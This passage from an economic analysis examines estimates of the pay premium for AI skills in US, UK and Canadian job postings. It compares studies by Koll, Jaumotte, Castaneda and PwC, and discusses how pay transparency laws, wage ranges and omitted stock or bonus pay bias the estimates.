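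Staffing agencies are a bigger problem because their postings may name the agency as the employer, so a comparison within one "firm" can cover jobs at dozens of clients in different industries. When Koll and colleagues excluded staffing and recruitment firms, which had placed 17% of the postings, the premium in their strictest comparison fell by more than half, from 2.4% to 1.0%, although they describe the premium as "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" across their checks. Excluding agencies comes closer to the intended comparison of jobs within one employer, so 1% is probably the better estimate of what an employer adds for a new skill in an otherwise similar job.

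The premium rises with the number of new skills a posting lists. In the strictest version with all postings, it is 1.6% for one new skill, 3.2% for two, 3.9% for three and 6.0% for four or more. These comparisons hold the total number of skills constant, so a posting with ten skills, four of them new, is compared with one that lists ten older skills.

Part of this increase probably comes from which skills are listed, because some kinds of new skill pay much better than others. With separate controls and firm-by-year effects, new information technology (IT) skills carry a premium of about 9%, and new skills in business and data analysis carry 4% to 5%. New skills in media and communications are associated with 3% to 4% lower pay. A posting with four or more new skills is most likely for a technical job, where the software changes every few years.

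### The premium for building AI and for using it

Here are the premia for the two kinds of AI skill, with other new skills for comparison. The estimates in both columns control for each firm in each year.

| New skill in the posting | Separate controls | Combined controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI-developer skill | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| AI-user skill | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Skill unrelated to AI | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Koll and colleagues report the first column's estimates in their abstract as "about 9 percent" and "about 4 percent". The result for AI users changes in the second column, where the regression compares jobs in the same occupation, industry and county. In that comparison, asking for ChatGPT adds no more to pay than asking for any other new skill. At the sample's average wage of $30.68 an hour, 1.4% is 43 cents.

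The combined controls remove about two-thirds of the AI-user premium, measured in log points, but only about a third of the AI-developer premium. Employers evidently mention AI tools mostly in industries and places where the occupation already pays well. For example, a Manhattan law firm may be more likely to ask for ChatGPT skills than a small-town firm, and it pays more whether or not it asks for them.

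The premium for AI-developer skills holds up better, which Koll and colleagues attribute to scarcity. Data on who has these skills support that explanation. Jaumotte and colleagues examined nearly 18 million online profiles of US workers and found that people with degrees in computing, science, engineering or mathematics account for nearly 60% of all AI-developer skills. AI-user skills are spread much more widely across fields of study. The Flash case suggested that a premium should disappear sooner when a skill takes less time to learn, and learning to use a chatbot takes a few weeks, far less time than a degree in statistics.

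But the 9% premium may have less to do with AI than it seems, because new IT skills of all kinds carry about the same premium in similar regressions. The group unrelated to AI looks much worse paid because it mixes cloud computing with social media management and food-safety certificates.

AI skills make up nearly a third of new IT skills, so the two estimates overlap. The relevant comparison is between PyTorch and other recent technical tools, and it could show only a small premium for AI itself.

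For postings that list both kinds of AI skill, the regression adds the two coefficients, which gives a pay premium of 7.4% in the strictest version. It would add them in any case, so the total doesn't show whether each skill makes the other more valuable.

Other evidence also suggests that employers pay little extra for skill in using AI. CBS News reports that in Payscale's 2026 survey, 55% of employers offered no premium, bonus or equity for strong AI skills, and only 14% offered higher base pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations to official earnings records. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, earnings had grown no faster for workers who used chatbots at work than for comparable workers who did not. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%, and the result was the same for daily users.

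The Danish study measures what happens to people who use the tools, many of them without being asked to, while a premium in postings reflects what an employer offers a new hire. Still, an effect below 2% is more consistent with the 1.4% in the strictest US comparison than with the 4% in the abstract.

### A different result for the United Kingdom

Jaumotte and colleagues ran similar regressions on 54.3 million US postings and 5.6 million UK postings from 2020 to 2024. They used combined controls for occupation, industry, county and year, but no firm controls.

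In the United States, AI-developer skills carried a premium of more than 8% and AI-user skills a premium close to 2%. In the United Kingdom, each carried a premium of about 7.5% to 8%. The premium for new skills in general was similar in the two countries, at 3% to 3.4%, but postings with four or more new skills paid 15.1% more in the United Kingdom and 8.5% more in the United States.

The IMF's summaries report that last result differently. Georgieva (2026), in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, gives the US and UK figures separately. The IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026) mentions US and UK postings together and then gives premia of "up to 15 percent" for multiple new skills, so an American reader could easily expect almost twice the US figure. Neither summary separates skills for building AI from skills for using it.

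The UK premium for AI users is hard to explain by scarcity, since learning to use ChatGPT takes no longer in the UK than in the US. The lack of firm controls may explain some of it. If the British employers that ask for AI tools are mostly firms that pay well in general, the estimated premium would include some of that higher pay. The many UK postings from recruitment agencies could also inflate the estimate, since excluding agencies cut the strictest US estimate of the premium for new skills by more than half.

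The UK figures fit the narrower estimates by García Lázaro and Rony, both about 9% for AI skills as a whole. An AI premium of that size in UK postings therefore looks fairly secure at this level of comparison. Whether using AI pays as well as building it remains uncertain, at least until someone repeats the comparison within firms.

### New job titles

Employers can also make a job look new by renaming it. Koll and colleagues tested whether employers pay more when they do this. They merged near-duplicates among about 73,000 job titles and counted a title as new if it first came into more than marginal use in 2011 or later.

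In the strictest version of the analysis, postings with a new title but no new skill offer 0.3% less pay than postings with neither. Postings with a new skill under an old title offer 2.2% more, and those with both offer about 3.6% more. A new title is therefore associated with higher pay only when the job also involves a new skill.

*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It uses the job descriptions that Americans wrote on census surveys from 2011 to 2023, and defines new work as titles that the Census Bureau had added to its list of occupations in recent decades, such as "artificial intelligence specialist", added in 2000. People in new work earned 17% more than others. The gap fell to 2.7% among people in the same detailed occupation, and to 1.8% with further controls for industry, county and personal characteristics.

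Much of the disagreement between the two results comes from the controls. Autor and colleagues don't control for skills, so their premium includes the pay for any new skills the new titles require. Jaumotte and colleagues report that 16.8% of US postings with new titles list a new skill, compared with 8.8% of other postings. Combining these shares with the title regressions gives a rough overall premium for new titles, including their new skills. This premium is about 1% with separate controls and no firm controls, which is not far from 1.8%, and about 0.1% in the strictest version.

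Both studies also suggest that the premium for new skills and job titles shrinks as they age. When Koll and colleagues counted only skills that first appeared after 2011, their strictest estimate of the premium rose from 2.4% to 3.8%, and with a rolling three-year window it was 4.3%. Autor and colleagues find that technology-related titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 pay 9.6% more than jobs that already existed in 1970. Titles introduced between 1980 and 2000 pay 4.0% more than those older jobs, and titles from the 1970s pay about the same as them.

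We would expect this pattern if supply gradually catches up with demand. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) describes related research on 6,259 technologies, in which 57% of the jobs associated with a technology require a degree when it emerges and 34% do eighty years later. But the pay comparisons are between old and new skills in the same years. They don't follow one skill as it ages, and the latest technologies may simply be more valuable than those of the 1970s ever were.

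### Skills linked to breakthrough patents

A skill can be new in job postings because the technology is new or because employers have changed their vocabulary. To distinguish the two, Koll and colleagues used US patents from 2010 to 2016. They gave a patent a high score if the wording of its summary differed from that of earlier patents but resembled that of patents from the next five years, and they counted the top tenth as breakthroughs.

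They then converted the breakthrough patents' summaries and Lightcast's descriptions of skills into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and linked a skill to a patent when the two were similar enough. 88% of all postings list at least one established skill linked to a breakthrough. Links to new skills are less common, and only 36.5% of the postings that list a new skill include one linked to a breakthrough.

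New skills without such a link carry a premium of about 4% to 6%, however many of them a posting lists. The premium is about 8% for postings with two linked skills and over 12% for those with seven or more. These estimates use separate controls and firm-by-year effects. The top of the range is based on few postings, since only 0.7% of postings with new skills list five or more linked ones. Still, the pattern is consistent with employers paying for new technology rather than for new terms in a posting.

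Koll and colleagues also used the patents to estimate how new skills affect pay. Their instrumental variable is the number of breakthrough patents linked to a posting's skills. For the method to work, this number must make the posting more likely to list a new skill but have no other connection with its pay.

The calculation divides the effect of patents on pay by their effect on the chance that a posting lists a new skill. Suppose that postings linked to 100 more patents are 10 percentage points more likely to list a new skill and pay 0.022 log points more. If the patents affect pay only through the new skill, then a new skill raises pay by 0.022 / 0.10 = 0.22 log points, or about 25%.

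The actual estimate is also close to that, at 24.6% with separate controls, but it falls to 11% with combined controls. Weighting patents by how often later patents cite them raises the estimates to about 62% and 63%. In slides about the study, Koll and colleagues give the range as 24% to 63%, which leaves out the 11%.

One clear strength of the instrument is that the patents predate the postings, so pay in 2022 can't have caused them. They also predict new skills well, which the method requires.

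The assumption that patents affect pay only through new skills is much harder to accept. A posting for a chip designer lists many established skills linked to breakthrough patents, and chip designers are well paid for those too. In postings with a new skill, all the listed skills together link to an average of 137 patents, of which the new skills account for only about three. If half of the 0.022 in the example were pay for established technical skills, the true premium would be 0.11 log points, half of what the method estimates.

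The estimates of 25% and 63% also seem too large. If the assumption held, the result should be an average of the premia for different new skills, weighted toward those most closely tied to patents. Yet even postings with seven or more linked skills pay only a little over 12% more. Koll and colleagues suggest that errors in identifying new skills make the ordinary estimates too low. They probably do, but errors large enough to turn 60% into 4% would leave the skill data almost meaningless. Pay rises with patent links, which is decent evidence that technology matters, but the 25% and 63% figures are not good estimates of what a new skill, let alone an AI skill, adds to pay.

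### When controls remove too much

Heavy controls are well justified in these data. Jaumotte and colleagues matched postings to large listed companies and found that those seeking new skills were bigger, more innovative and less short of finance. Such companies would probably pay well whatever skills they listed. In the census data, controlling for occupation alone removed most of the premium for new work, which suggests that the job title itself did not account for most of the pay difference.

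Yet some of what firm controls remove may be a real return to the skill, as with the marketer who becomes a developer. Suppose a technology company pays all its analysts 15% more than other firms do. If some of those analysts can't build machine learning models, the 15% is a premium for working at that company, and the controls correctly remove it. But if the company hires only analysts who can build them, analysts need the skill to get the higher pay, and the controls remove most of the skill's value.

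Job postings don't show who was hired or where that person worked before, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases. The Danish records can, at least for chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found that people who used chatbots were more likely than others to have changed occupation since the tools arrived, often moving into IT support or office work. Those who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. A regression that compares people within the same occupation would not capture this gain.

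However, people often change jobs because they are offered more money, so part of the 12 points would have appeared without any chatbot. Ambitious workers may also be quicker to try new tools and to change jobs. There were too few job switchers to raise the average earnings of chatbot users, which suggests that the controls have not yet hidden a large gain from using AI.

Controls for county and year can hide wage gains for people without the skill. Jaumotte and colleagues estimate that when the share of local postings with new skills rises by one percentage point, average hourly wages in the area rise by 2.3%. A 6.5% premium on one job in a hundred would raise the average by less than 0.1%, so almost all of the increase would have to come from higher pay in other jobs.

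The estimated effect is large for so few postings. The estimate relies on each area's mix of occupations in 2000 and on early demand for new skills in California and the United Kingdom, and areas that already had many engineers and managers may have prospered for other reasons. For new AI skills alone, Jaumotte and colleagues find no significant overall effect on local wages. The gains that heavy controls remove from the estimates are therefore more likely to come from AI developers moving to better jobs than from AI skills raising pay for everyone nearby.

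## Pay transparency laws: which postings show a wage and what it leaves out

Estimates of the AI premium from job postings cover only postings that state pay, which are far more common now than a decade ago. *Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reports that the share of Lightcast's US postings that state pay rose from an average of 15% before 2018 to about 53% since January 2024. A regression on 2024 postings therefore covers a much broader group of jobs than one on 2015 postings.

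Pay transparency laws account for part of the rise in postings that show a wage. In January 2021, Colorado began requiring employers to state expected pay in job postings. New York City followed in November 2022, and California and Washington in January 2023. About a dozen states besides Colorado now have similar rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Colorado's Salary Laws Sparked a Global Push for Open Pay* (2026). Employers must give a good-faith estimate, usually a range, and most of the laws exempt very small firms.

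The share of postings that show pay rose by an average of 20 percentage points in the month each of the first four laws took effect. But it also rose by 27 points between January 2020 and March 2025 in states without a law, so employers' habits were changing anyway. Some of that rise may come from large job sites adding their own salary estimates, which are not employers' offers. If a site predicts pay from job title and location alone, two postings with the same title and location get the same figure even if only one lists machine learning as a skill. This would pull the measured AI premium within job titles toward zero.

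The New York Fed economists estimate that about 24% of the postings covered by the four laws still left out pay in January 2025. Before the laws, the largest firms were the least likely to state pay, but afterward they were about as likely to state it as the smallest firms.

### How disclosure alone can move the premium

Suppose AI skills add 10% to pay at every firm. Lower-paying firms pay 80,000 for ordinary jobs and 88,000 for AI jobs, while high-paying firms pay 120,000 and 132,000. The high-paying firms post 20% of all ordinary jobs and 60% of all AI jobs.

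| Postings that state pay | Average for ordinary jobs | Average for AI jobs | Raw premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest firms only | 80,000 | 88,000 | 10% |
| All firms | 88,000 | 114,400 | 30% |
| All firms, except for AI jobs at high-paying firms | 88,000 | 88,000 | 0% |

The raw premium triples when the high-paying firms start disclosing pay, even though no job's pay has changed. If those firms disclose pay only for their ordinary jobs, the premium disappears.

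Firm fixed effects would give the correct 10% in all three cases, but they don't help when a firm chooses which of its own AI postings show pay. A firm that states pay for junior machine learning engineers and withholds it for senior ones will seem to pay less for AI skills than it does.

Arnold, Quach and Taska (2025), in *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market*, compared Lightcast postings from Colorado with those from other states in 2020 and 2021. The share of Colorado postings that stated pay rose from about 35% to nearly 70%. After the law took effect, more than four-fifths of employers in Colorado with at least 100 postings stated pay in some postings but not others. In 2021, less than half of postings in the highest-paid tenth of occupations stated pay, compared with about 65% in the lowest-paid tenth.

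Arnold and colleagues also estimate roughly how much this selection matters. Average posted pay in Colorado rose 7.3% relative to other states when they controlled only for firm and month, but 3.6% when they compared the same occupation at the same firm in the same county. About half of the apparent raise therefore came from firms starting to reveal pay for their better-paid jobs.

Arnold and colleagues attribute the other half to stronger competition between employers once workers could see what other firms paid. *Effects of Pay Transparency Laws on the Labor Market* (He and Upmanyu, 2026) likewise compared only jobs that had stated pay both before and after the laws, and found increases of 3.8% in Colorado and 3.6% in California and Washington.

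The AI premium doesn't change if every job's pay rises by the same percentage, but it can change a lot when the mix of postings that show a wage changes. An increase in the raw premium after 2022 could therefore partly reflect jobs whose wages weren't posted before.

The direction of the bias depends on which employers were hiding pay. Batra, Michaud and Mongey (2023), in *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information*, found that posted wages were 40% higher than official US figures in low-wage occupations and 20% lower in high-wage ones. If workers in a low-wage occupation earn $20 an hour and those in a high-wage occupation earn $50, the gap is 150%, but the postings would show $28 and $40, a gap of 43%.

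AI jobs are mostly in well-paid occupations, so sparse disclosure probably made the early raw premia too small. Disclosure doesn't explain all of the 20% shortfall, because the official data include experienced staff, who earn more than new hires. The distortion may also have shrunk. Batra and colleagues found pay in just 14% of postings, close to the New York Fed's figure for the years before 2018.

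### Why an employer would hide good pay

One would expect firms that pay well to say so in their job advertisements. *Wage Information and Applicant Selection* (Balgova, Tekleselassie and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, suggests that doing so would bring them more applicants. It reports a field experiment in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, with 447 real vacancies at 315 small and medium-sized firms. The firms set the salaries, and the researchers decided at random whether each advertisement would state them.

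Stating the salary had no significant effect on the average number of applicants, but it drew more people to well-paid vacancies and fewer to badly paid ones. Applicants scored about the same on tests of reasoning and other abilities whether or not the salary was stated.

Balgova and colleagues suggest that employers leave pay out of postings because they can't tell in advance how productive a new worker will be and don't want to commit to a wage that may prove too high. Arnold and colleagues think employers also want room to bargain over their best-paid jobs.

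Both explanations could apply to AI specialists, whose ability is presumably hard to judge in an interview. But the average firm in the experiment had fewer than twelve employees, and more than half of the vacancies required no more than a primary education. The results are therefore weak evidence of how machine learning engineers would respond to a stated salary.

### Ranges and their midpoints

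Most postings that state pay give a range. Using the midpoint as the wage works well if new hires start at about the same point in every range and the ranges are equally wide.

Suppose a firm advertises an ordinary job at 90,000 to 110,000 and an AI job at 90,000 to 150,000. The midpoints are 100,000 and 120,000, so the premium at the midpoint is 20%. If the firm usually starts people a quarter of the way up the range, starting pay is 95,000 and 105,000, and the premium is 10.5%. If AI specialists negotiate the top of their range while everyone else starts at the midpoint, the premium is 50%.

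The average wage range in Batra and colleagues' data spans 28% of its midpoint, for example $32,000 to $42,000, and high-wage firms post more ranges and wider ones. Ranges for AI jobs are therefore probably wider than average, so using midpoints could overstate the premium. Koll and colleagues found a lower premium in postings with a single figure, which is consistent with this.

The US laws set no explicit limit on the width of a range, so an employer could comply while revealing almost nothing. He and Upmanyu tested for this with an index that equals 0 for a posting without pay and 1 for a single figure. For a range, it is

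1 − (upper bound − midpoint) / midpoint

which gives 0.90 for the ordinary job above and 0.75 for the AI job. The laws raised the index by about 21 points on a scale of 100, nearly as much as they raised the share of postings with any pay (25 points). Employers became less likely to give a single figure, but He and Upmanyu found no significant widening of the ranges themselves. Arnold and colleagues found none in Colorado either. The laws seem to have added real information, though they can't fix the problem of where in the range a new hire starts.

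### Bonuses, shares and bargaining

Even an exact figure can leave out much of what a job pays. New York City's rule covers only base pay, so employers may leave out extras such as bonuses, commissions and stock (New York City Commission on Human Rights, *Salary Transparency in Job Advertisements*, 2022). California doesn't require employers to include bonuses either, according to the National Law Review. Colorado, however, asks for a general description of other compensation.

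These omissions affect the measured premium if AI specialists receive more of their pay in other forms. Suppose an AI engineer gets a salary of 200,000 and shares worth 100,000 a year, while another engineer gets 160,000 and 20,000. The AI engineer's premium is 25% on salary but 67% on total pay.

OpenAI is the extreme case. Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that its stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000. The figure comes from data the company shared with investors. According to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis cited by TechSpot, it is 34 times the typical level at large technology companies before they went public. The average includes staff who are not AI specialists, and a few very large grants could raise it well above what most employees get. Still, the salary in an OpenAI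 job posting is probably a small part of what the job pays.

Carta, which manages share ownership for start-ups, found that pay packages for AI and machine learning engineers had grown by more than 30% in a year. By contrast, the average package for a start-up employee hired in 2025, counted in shares, was half the size of one in 2022, according to Walker in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. If the engineers' gains came largely in shares, salary data would miss most of the increase.

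Employers outside the technology industry may also be paying for AI skills in ways that postings don't show. Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026) reports that employers are using bonuses and performance pools because their pay bands (the salary ranges for each grade) have not kept up. Not all employers do this, since many told Payscale that they pay nothing extra for these skills.

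None of this gives a typical figure for bonuses and shares in AI jobs. Leaving them out probably makes the posted premium too small for people who build AI at technology firms. The omission is unlikely to matter much for an office worker who uses a chatbot.

Bargaining also creates a gap between posted and received pay. An earlier US survey, which Hazell and Taska cite, implies that 30% to 65% of workers take the wage the employer offers. The rest may bargain, and highly educated, well-paid workers are especially likely to.

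### The case for posted wages

The main evidence for relying on posted wages is still that they closely track new hires' pay. Hazell and Taska's *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (2023) compared Lightcast's posted wages, averaged by state, industry and occupation in each quarter from 2010 to 2020, with new hires' pay in the US government's household survey. Where posted wages were 1% higher, new hires' pay was about 1.06% higher, and in most versions of the test the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from one-to-one.

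Hazell and Taska think posted wages are reliable partly because advertising costs money, which discourages employers from posting outdated figures. Most advertisements also disappear within a few weeks.

Posted wages track survey pay less closely than the 1.06 suggests. In one comparison of states, they explained only 3% of the remaining variation in survey pay, although survey wages are noisy too. The main sample contains just 0.8% of US vacancies because Hazell and Taska needed jobs that stated a single wage and appeared in several quarters. They excluded wage ranges, so their result doesn't validate the range midpoints that most estimates of AI pay premia depend on.

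The average posted pay for a group could also match actual pay even if pay in the group's AI postings were far off. If 5% of postings for software developers ask for AI skills and these overstate pay by 20%, the average for all developers is off by only about 1%. The overstatement would be hard to detect by comparing averages, but it would raise the measured AI premium among developers by about 20 percentage points.

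Posted wages can also move differently from earnings. After Colorado's law, posted pay for the same jobs rose by 3.6%, while the earnings that workers reported to the website Glassdoor rose by 1.3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the second includes people already in their jobs, but relying on postings alone might overstate how much earnings rose.

A sudden shortage of AI specialists might also take a while to show up in posted wages. Hazell and Taska found that the posted wage for a given job at a given workplace typically changed only once every five or six quarters.

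### Skills listed and skills used

Employers may list skills that the people they hire don't use. To check this, Daly, Groes and Jensen (2025), in *Skill demand versus skill use*, matched 2,750 newly hired workers in Denmark to the postings for their jobs. The workers had described their main tasks in their own words for a labour force survey between 2007 and 2017. Daly and colleagues sorted the skills in both texts into nine broad categories, such as cognitive, financial and customer service.

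When a worker named a main skill, the matched posting had asked for it about 89% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because employers ask for so many skills. About 90% of the postings mentioned social skills, so a worker who named social skills would usually match even a random posting.

Of the nine skills, specific computer skills are the closest to AI skills. They appeared in 39% of all the matched postings and in 68% of the postings for workers who named them as a main skill. Postings therefore do contain information about the work, but nearly a third of the postings for these workers left the skills out. If postings omit AI skills at a similar rate, a fair number of AI jobs end up in the comparison group and shrink the measured premium.

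Agreement in the other direction is much lower. Only 14% of the skills in a posting were among the worker's main skills, and only 9% for specific computer skills. Most workers named just one main skill, while the average posting asked for six kinds, so the other skills may still have been used. Daly and colleagues interpret the postings as showing which skills a job involves at all, and the survey as showing which ones it uses intensively.

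Workers in jobs that asked for cognitive or management skills earned substantially more if these were also their main skills. A premium estimated from postings is an average across people who use a skill all day and people who rarely need it, so it may well understate the premium a full-time AI specialist earns.

### Ontario in 2026: more wages and more mentions of AI

Since January 1, 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to state expected pay in job postings and disclose any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings* explains that a plain statement that AI is used is enough for the disclosure.

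Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, found that the share of Ontario postings on the site that include pay rose from 49% just before the law to 71% in June 2026. It also found that the share mentioning terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026.

AI mentions increased in all 48 occupations, with especially large jumps in pharmacy, retail and personal care. The researchers conclude that their tracker used to measure demand for AI skills in Ontario but now mainly measures the use of AI in recruitment there.

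A wage regression that counts every mention of AI as a skill requirement would badly underestimate the premium here. Suppose that 5 of 100 postings list AI skills and pay 120, while the other 95 pay 100, so the premium is 20%. The law then leads employers to add a sentence about AI screening to 20 of the 95. The 25 postings that mention AI now pay 104 on average, and the estimated premium drops to 4%. It could turn negative if the 20 are mostly for cashiers and shelf stockers, who earn less than average.

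Restricting the data to postings that state pay would not solve the problem, because pay disclosure rose most in the same sectors where AI mentions rose most. Many of the postings that newly enter the wage data therefore mention AI only because the law requires it.

AI mentions also rose in the rest of Canada, from 4% to 12% of postings, partly because large retailers used the same wording in every province. Pay disclosure barely rose outside Ontario and British Columbia, which has had its own pay law since 2023. A researcher who used the rest of Canada as an unaffected comparison group would underestimate how much the Ontario law increased AI mentions.

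Ontario's *O. Reg. 476/24* lets employers omit pay from postings for any job whose expected pay, or the top of its range, exceeds 200,000 Canadian dollars a year. An employer who expects to pay between 170,000 and 210,000 can omit the range, even if the person hired gets 175,000. Pay disclosure rose least in well-paid fields such as banking and finance, and it fell slightly in postings for physicians and surgeons. Postings for senior AI specialists are likely to lack pay figures for the same reason. Employers can also leave stock options and purely discretionary bonuses out of the pay they post.

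Researchers can reduce the errors that screening notices cause by counting only postings that name at least two AI skills, since a notice usually contains only the general term. This restriction made little difference to Castaneda and colleagues' US estimates, but it would matter far more in Canadian data from 2026.

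## Job postings after ChatGPT: how much the premium rose

Employers have asked for AI skills far more often since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and two sets of figures show the pay premium rising over the same period. Castaneda and colleagues found a moderate rise across ten million US postings. The headline premium in the yearly report from PwC, a global accounting and consulting firm, rose from 25% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, but most of that increase probably comes from a change of method.

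### Ten million US postings

Castaneda and colleagues took a random sample of Lightcast's US postings from 2018 to 2025. Before late 2022, between 1% and 1.5% of postings listed an AI skill, and by the end of 2025 nearly 3.5% did. The adjusted premium fluctuated without a clear trend until late 2022, then rose to almost 30%.

That 30% is probably also in log points. Its source chart shows 0.3 without a unit, but the wage regressions in the appendix use the logarithm of salary and give coefficients of the same size. If so, the premium is 35%, which is what a coefficient of 0.30 converts to.

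In the appendix, the coefficient is about 0.22 for the years through 2022 and about 0.28 for 2023 to 2025, so the average premium rose from roughly 24% to 32%.

Much of the early volatility is likely to be noise. Only about 36% of the postings include pay, and through 2022 only about 11,000 of those listed AI skills, or some 550 a quarter. With so few postings, a quarterly estimate would have a margin of error of about ±0.035 and would swing by several points even if the true premium had not changed.

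The regressions do not control for occupation, and their controls for education and experience are weaker than they look, because 46% of the postings list no education requirement and 55% list no experience requirement. The regressions treat a research scientist and a warehouse worker in the same industry and state as alike if their postings list neither requirement.

### The rise at smaller firms

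Castaneda and colleagues split employers into companies in the S&P 500 (an index of large US companies), other large firms, and small and medium-sized firms. The S&P 500 companies always asked for AI skills most often. The share of their postings that did so rose from 2–3% to about 7%, while the share in the other two groups roughly tripled, to about 3%.

The premium rose most at the smaller firms. Before late 2022 it was about 15% to 20% in all three groups, and it then approached 30% at the smaller firms. Castaneda and colleagues suggest that these firms have begun to compete for AI workers they did not previously look for, but AI jobs may instead be more unusual at small firms.

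The definition of a small firm adds some doubt. Job postings don't state how many people a company employs, so the researchers classified companies by their number of postings in the 2018 part of the sample. They set the cutoff at six because it best matched a language model's classification of 1,000 employers. But a company founded after 2018 has no postings from that year. If such companies count as small, the group includes AI start-ups that have since become large and pay very well, and their growth would raise the "small firm" premium.

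### Remote work, parental leave and other benefits

Castaneda and colleagues searched the postings for phrases that indicate six benefits other than pay, then compared AI postings with the rest. AI postings were more likely to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture, and slightly less likely to mention paid leave or help with tuition fees.

Most of these gaps remained after controlling for pay, education, experience, industry, state and broad occupation, though the gap in remote work shrank noticeably once occupation was included. For example, Walmart offers remote work in 26% of its AI postings and 1% of its others, partly because jobs such as stacking shelves can't be done from home. Within computer and mathematical occupations, the figures are 19% for AI postings and 16% for the rest.

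A benefit that a posting leaves out may still exist. Only 3% of Amazon's AI postings mention paid leave, compared with 47% of its other postings, but its machine learning engineers presumably get paid leave too. Mentions of an inclusive culture are even harder to interpret, because the search counted phrases such as "team culture" and "creative freedom", and these mentions fell steeply in 2025, when many US employers were changing their public language about diversity.

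Castaneda and colleagues cite an estimate that US technology workers would give up an average of 25% of their pay for remote or hybrid work. If AI jobs in computer occupations are 3 percentage points more likely to offer it, this would add 0.03 × 25%, or less than 1% of pay, to the premium. At Walmart it would add about 6%, but the gap in remote work there mostly reflects the difference between office and shop jobs.

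The study left out health insurance and pensions, which could matter more. Suppose an AI job pays 132 and another job pays 100, and each comes with health insurance worth 20. The premium is 32% on pay but 27% on the whole package. Including company shares would raise the measured premium, since AI specialists at technology firms often receive more of them.

The regressions also show how the premium differs between postings that mention remote work and postings that don't.

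| Years | AI premium, no mention of remote work | AI premium, remote work mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 25% | 14% |
| 2023–2025 | 35% | 18% |

After 2022, remote postings without AI skills offered about 14% more than similar non-remote ones, while remote and non-remote AI postings offered almost the same pay. Castaneda and colleagues interpret the lower AI premium in remote jobs as a sign that AI workers accept less pay in return for working from home.

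I think the comparison group is a simpler explanation. Remote jobs are nearly all office jobs, so looking only at remote postings excludes warehouse, kitchen and shop-floor jobs. This works as a crude control for occupation, and it cuts the premium almost in half. The premium also rose less after 2022 among postings that mention remote work, by 0.04 log points compared with 0.08 among those that don't.

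There is weaker support for the broader claim that high pay and good benefits increasingly go together in AI jobs. At the smaller firms, signs that benefits replaced pay faded after 2022, and AI jobs that offered health and well-being benefits began to carry a larger premium. But at S&P 500 companies, the link between high pay and good benefits mostly disappeared.

### PwC's 25%, 56% and 62%

PwC's figures also come from Lightcast's postings, and PwC presents them as a series. The editions differ in several ways.

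| Edition | Year of the postings | Headline premium | Comparison | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 25% | AI and other postings in the same occupation | United States |
| 2025 | 2024 | 56%, later given as 57% | Same occupation in the text, sectors in the chart | 24 in the dataset |
| 2026 | 2025 | 62% | AI and other postings in the same sector, averaged over 16 sectors | 27 in the dataset |

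For the 2024 edition, PwC's *AI Jobs Barometer* gives pay gaps within detailed occupations in five countries. It includes only occupations with enough AI postings to compare. These are some of the results:

| Country | All jobs (average) | Accountants | Financial analysts | Lawyers | Database specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 25% | 18% | 33% | 49% | 53% |
| UK | 14% | 5% | 32% | 27% | 58% |
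| Canada | 11% | 17% | – | – | 8% |
| Singapore | 7% | 4% | 11% | 5% | 35% |
| Australia | 6% | – | – | – | 14% |

The 25% premium is the US average and the highest of the five countries, whose simple average is about 13%. These figures don't separate the effect of AI skills from that of seniority or employer. A posting for a lawyer with AI skills may well come from a large commercial firm, while many other lawyer postings come from small practices that pay less. With much finer controls, Koll and colleagues found US premia of about 9% for building AI and 4% or less for using it.

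A year later, PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025) put the premium at 56%, "up from 25% last year". The text describes a comparison between workers in the same occupation, such as logistics managers, who differ only in whether they have AI skills. The methodology appendix also describes a comparison within occupations, by country, but the chart that accompanies the 56% figure shows premia by sector.

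The data had also changed, because Lightcast had improved how it removes duplicates and the list of AI skills had grown to 376. Besides PyTorch and deep learning, the list includes "Servomotor", "Screen Reader" and "AI Skill (201-250)", which is apparently a leftover heading. A longer list usually lowers the premium, so the list's growth probably doesn't explain why the premium doubled.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), the latest edition, reports a premium of 62%. According to notes under the chart in both the report and an accompanying slide deck, PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), PwC calculated the gap in average pay between AI and non-AI postings in each sector, then averaged the gaps across 16 sectors. The estimates do not control for education, experience or location, according to the slides. This comparison is much broader than PwC's description of the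 premium as the gap between roles that require AI skills and "comparable roles" that don't. The slides illustrate that description with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills.

PwC also published sector premia for individual countries. Here are the figures for 2025, with those for the PwC analysis of the United States and the PwC analysis of the United Kingdom beside the global ones:

| Sector | All countries | US | UK |
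|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer markets | 118% | 150% | 64% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Energy, utilities and resources | 75% | 87% | 55% |
| Manufacturing | 73% | 78% | 25% |
| Professional services | 67% | 55% | 36% |
| Financial services | 53% | 54% | 62% |
| Health | 37% | 39% | 15% |
| Government and public sector | 16% | 24% | 12% |

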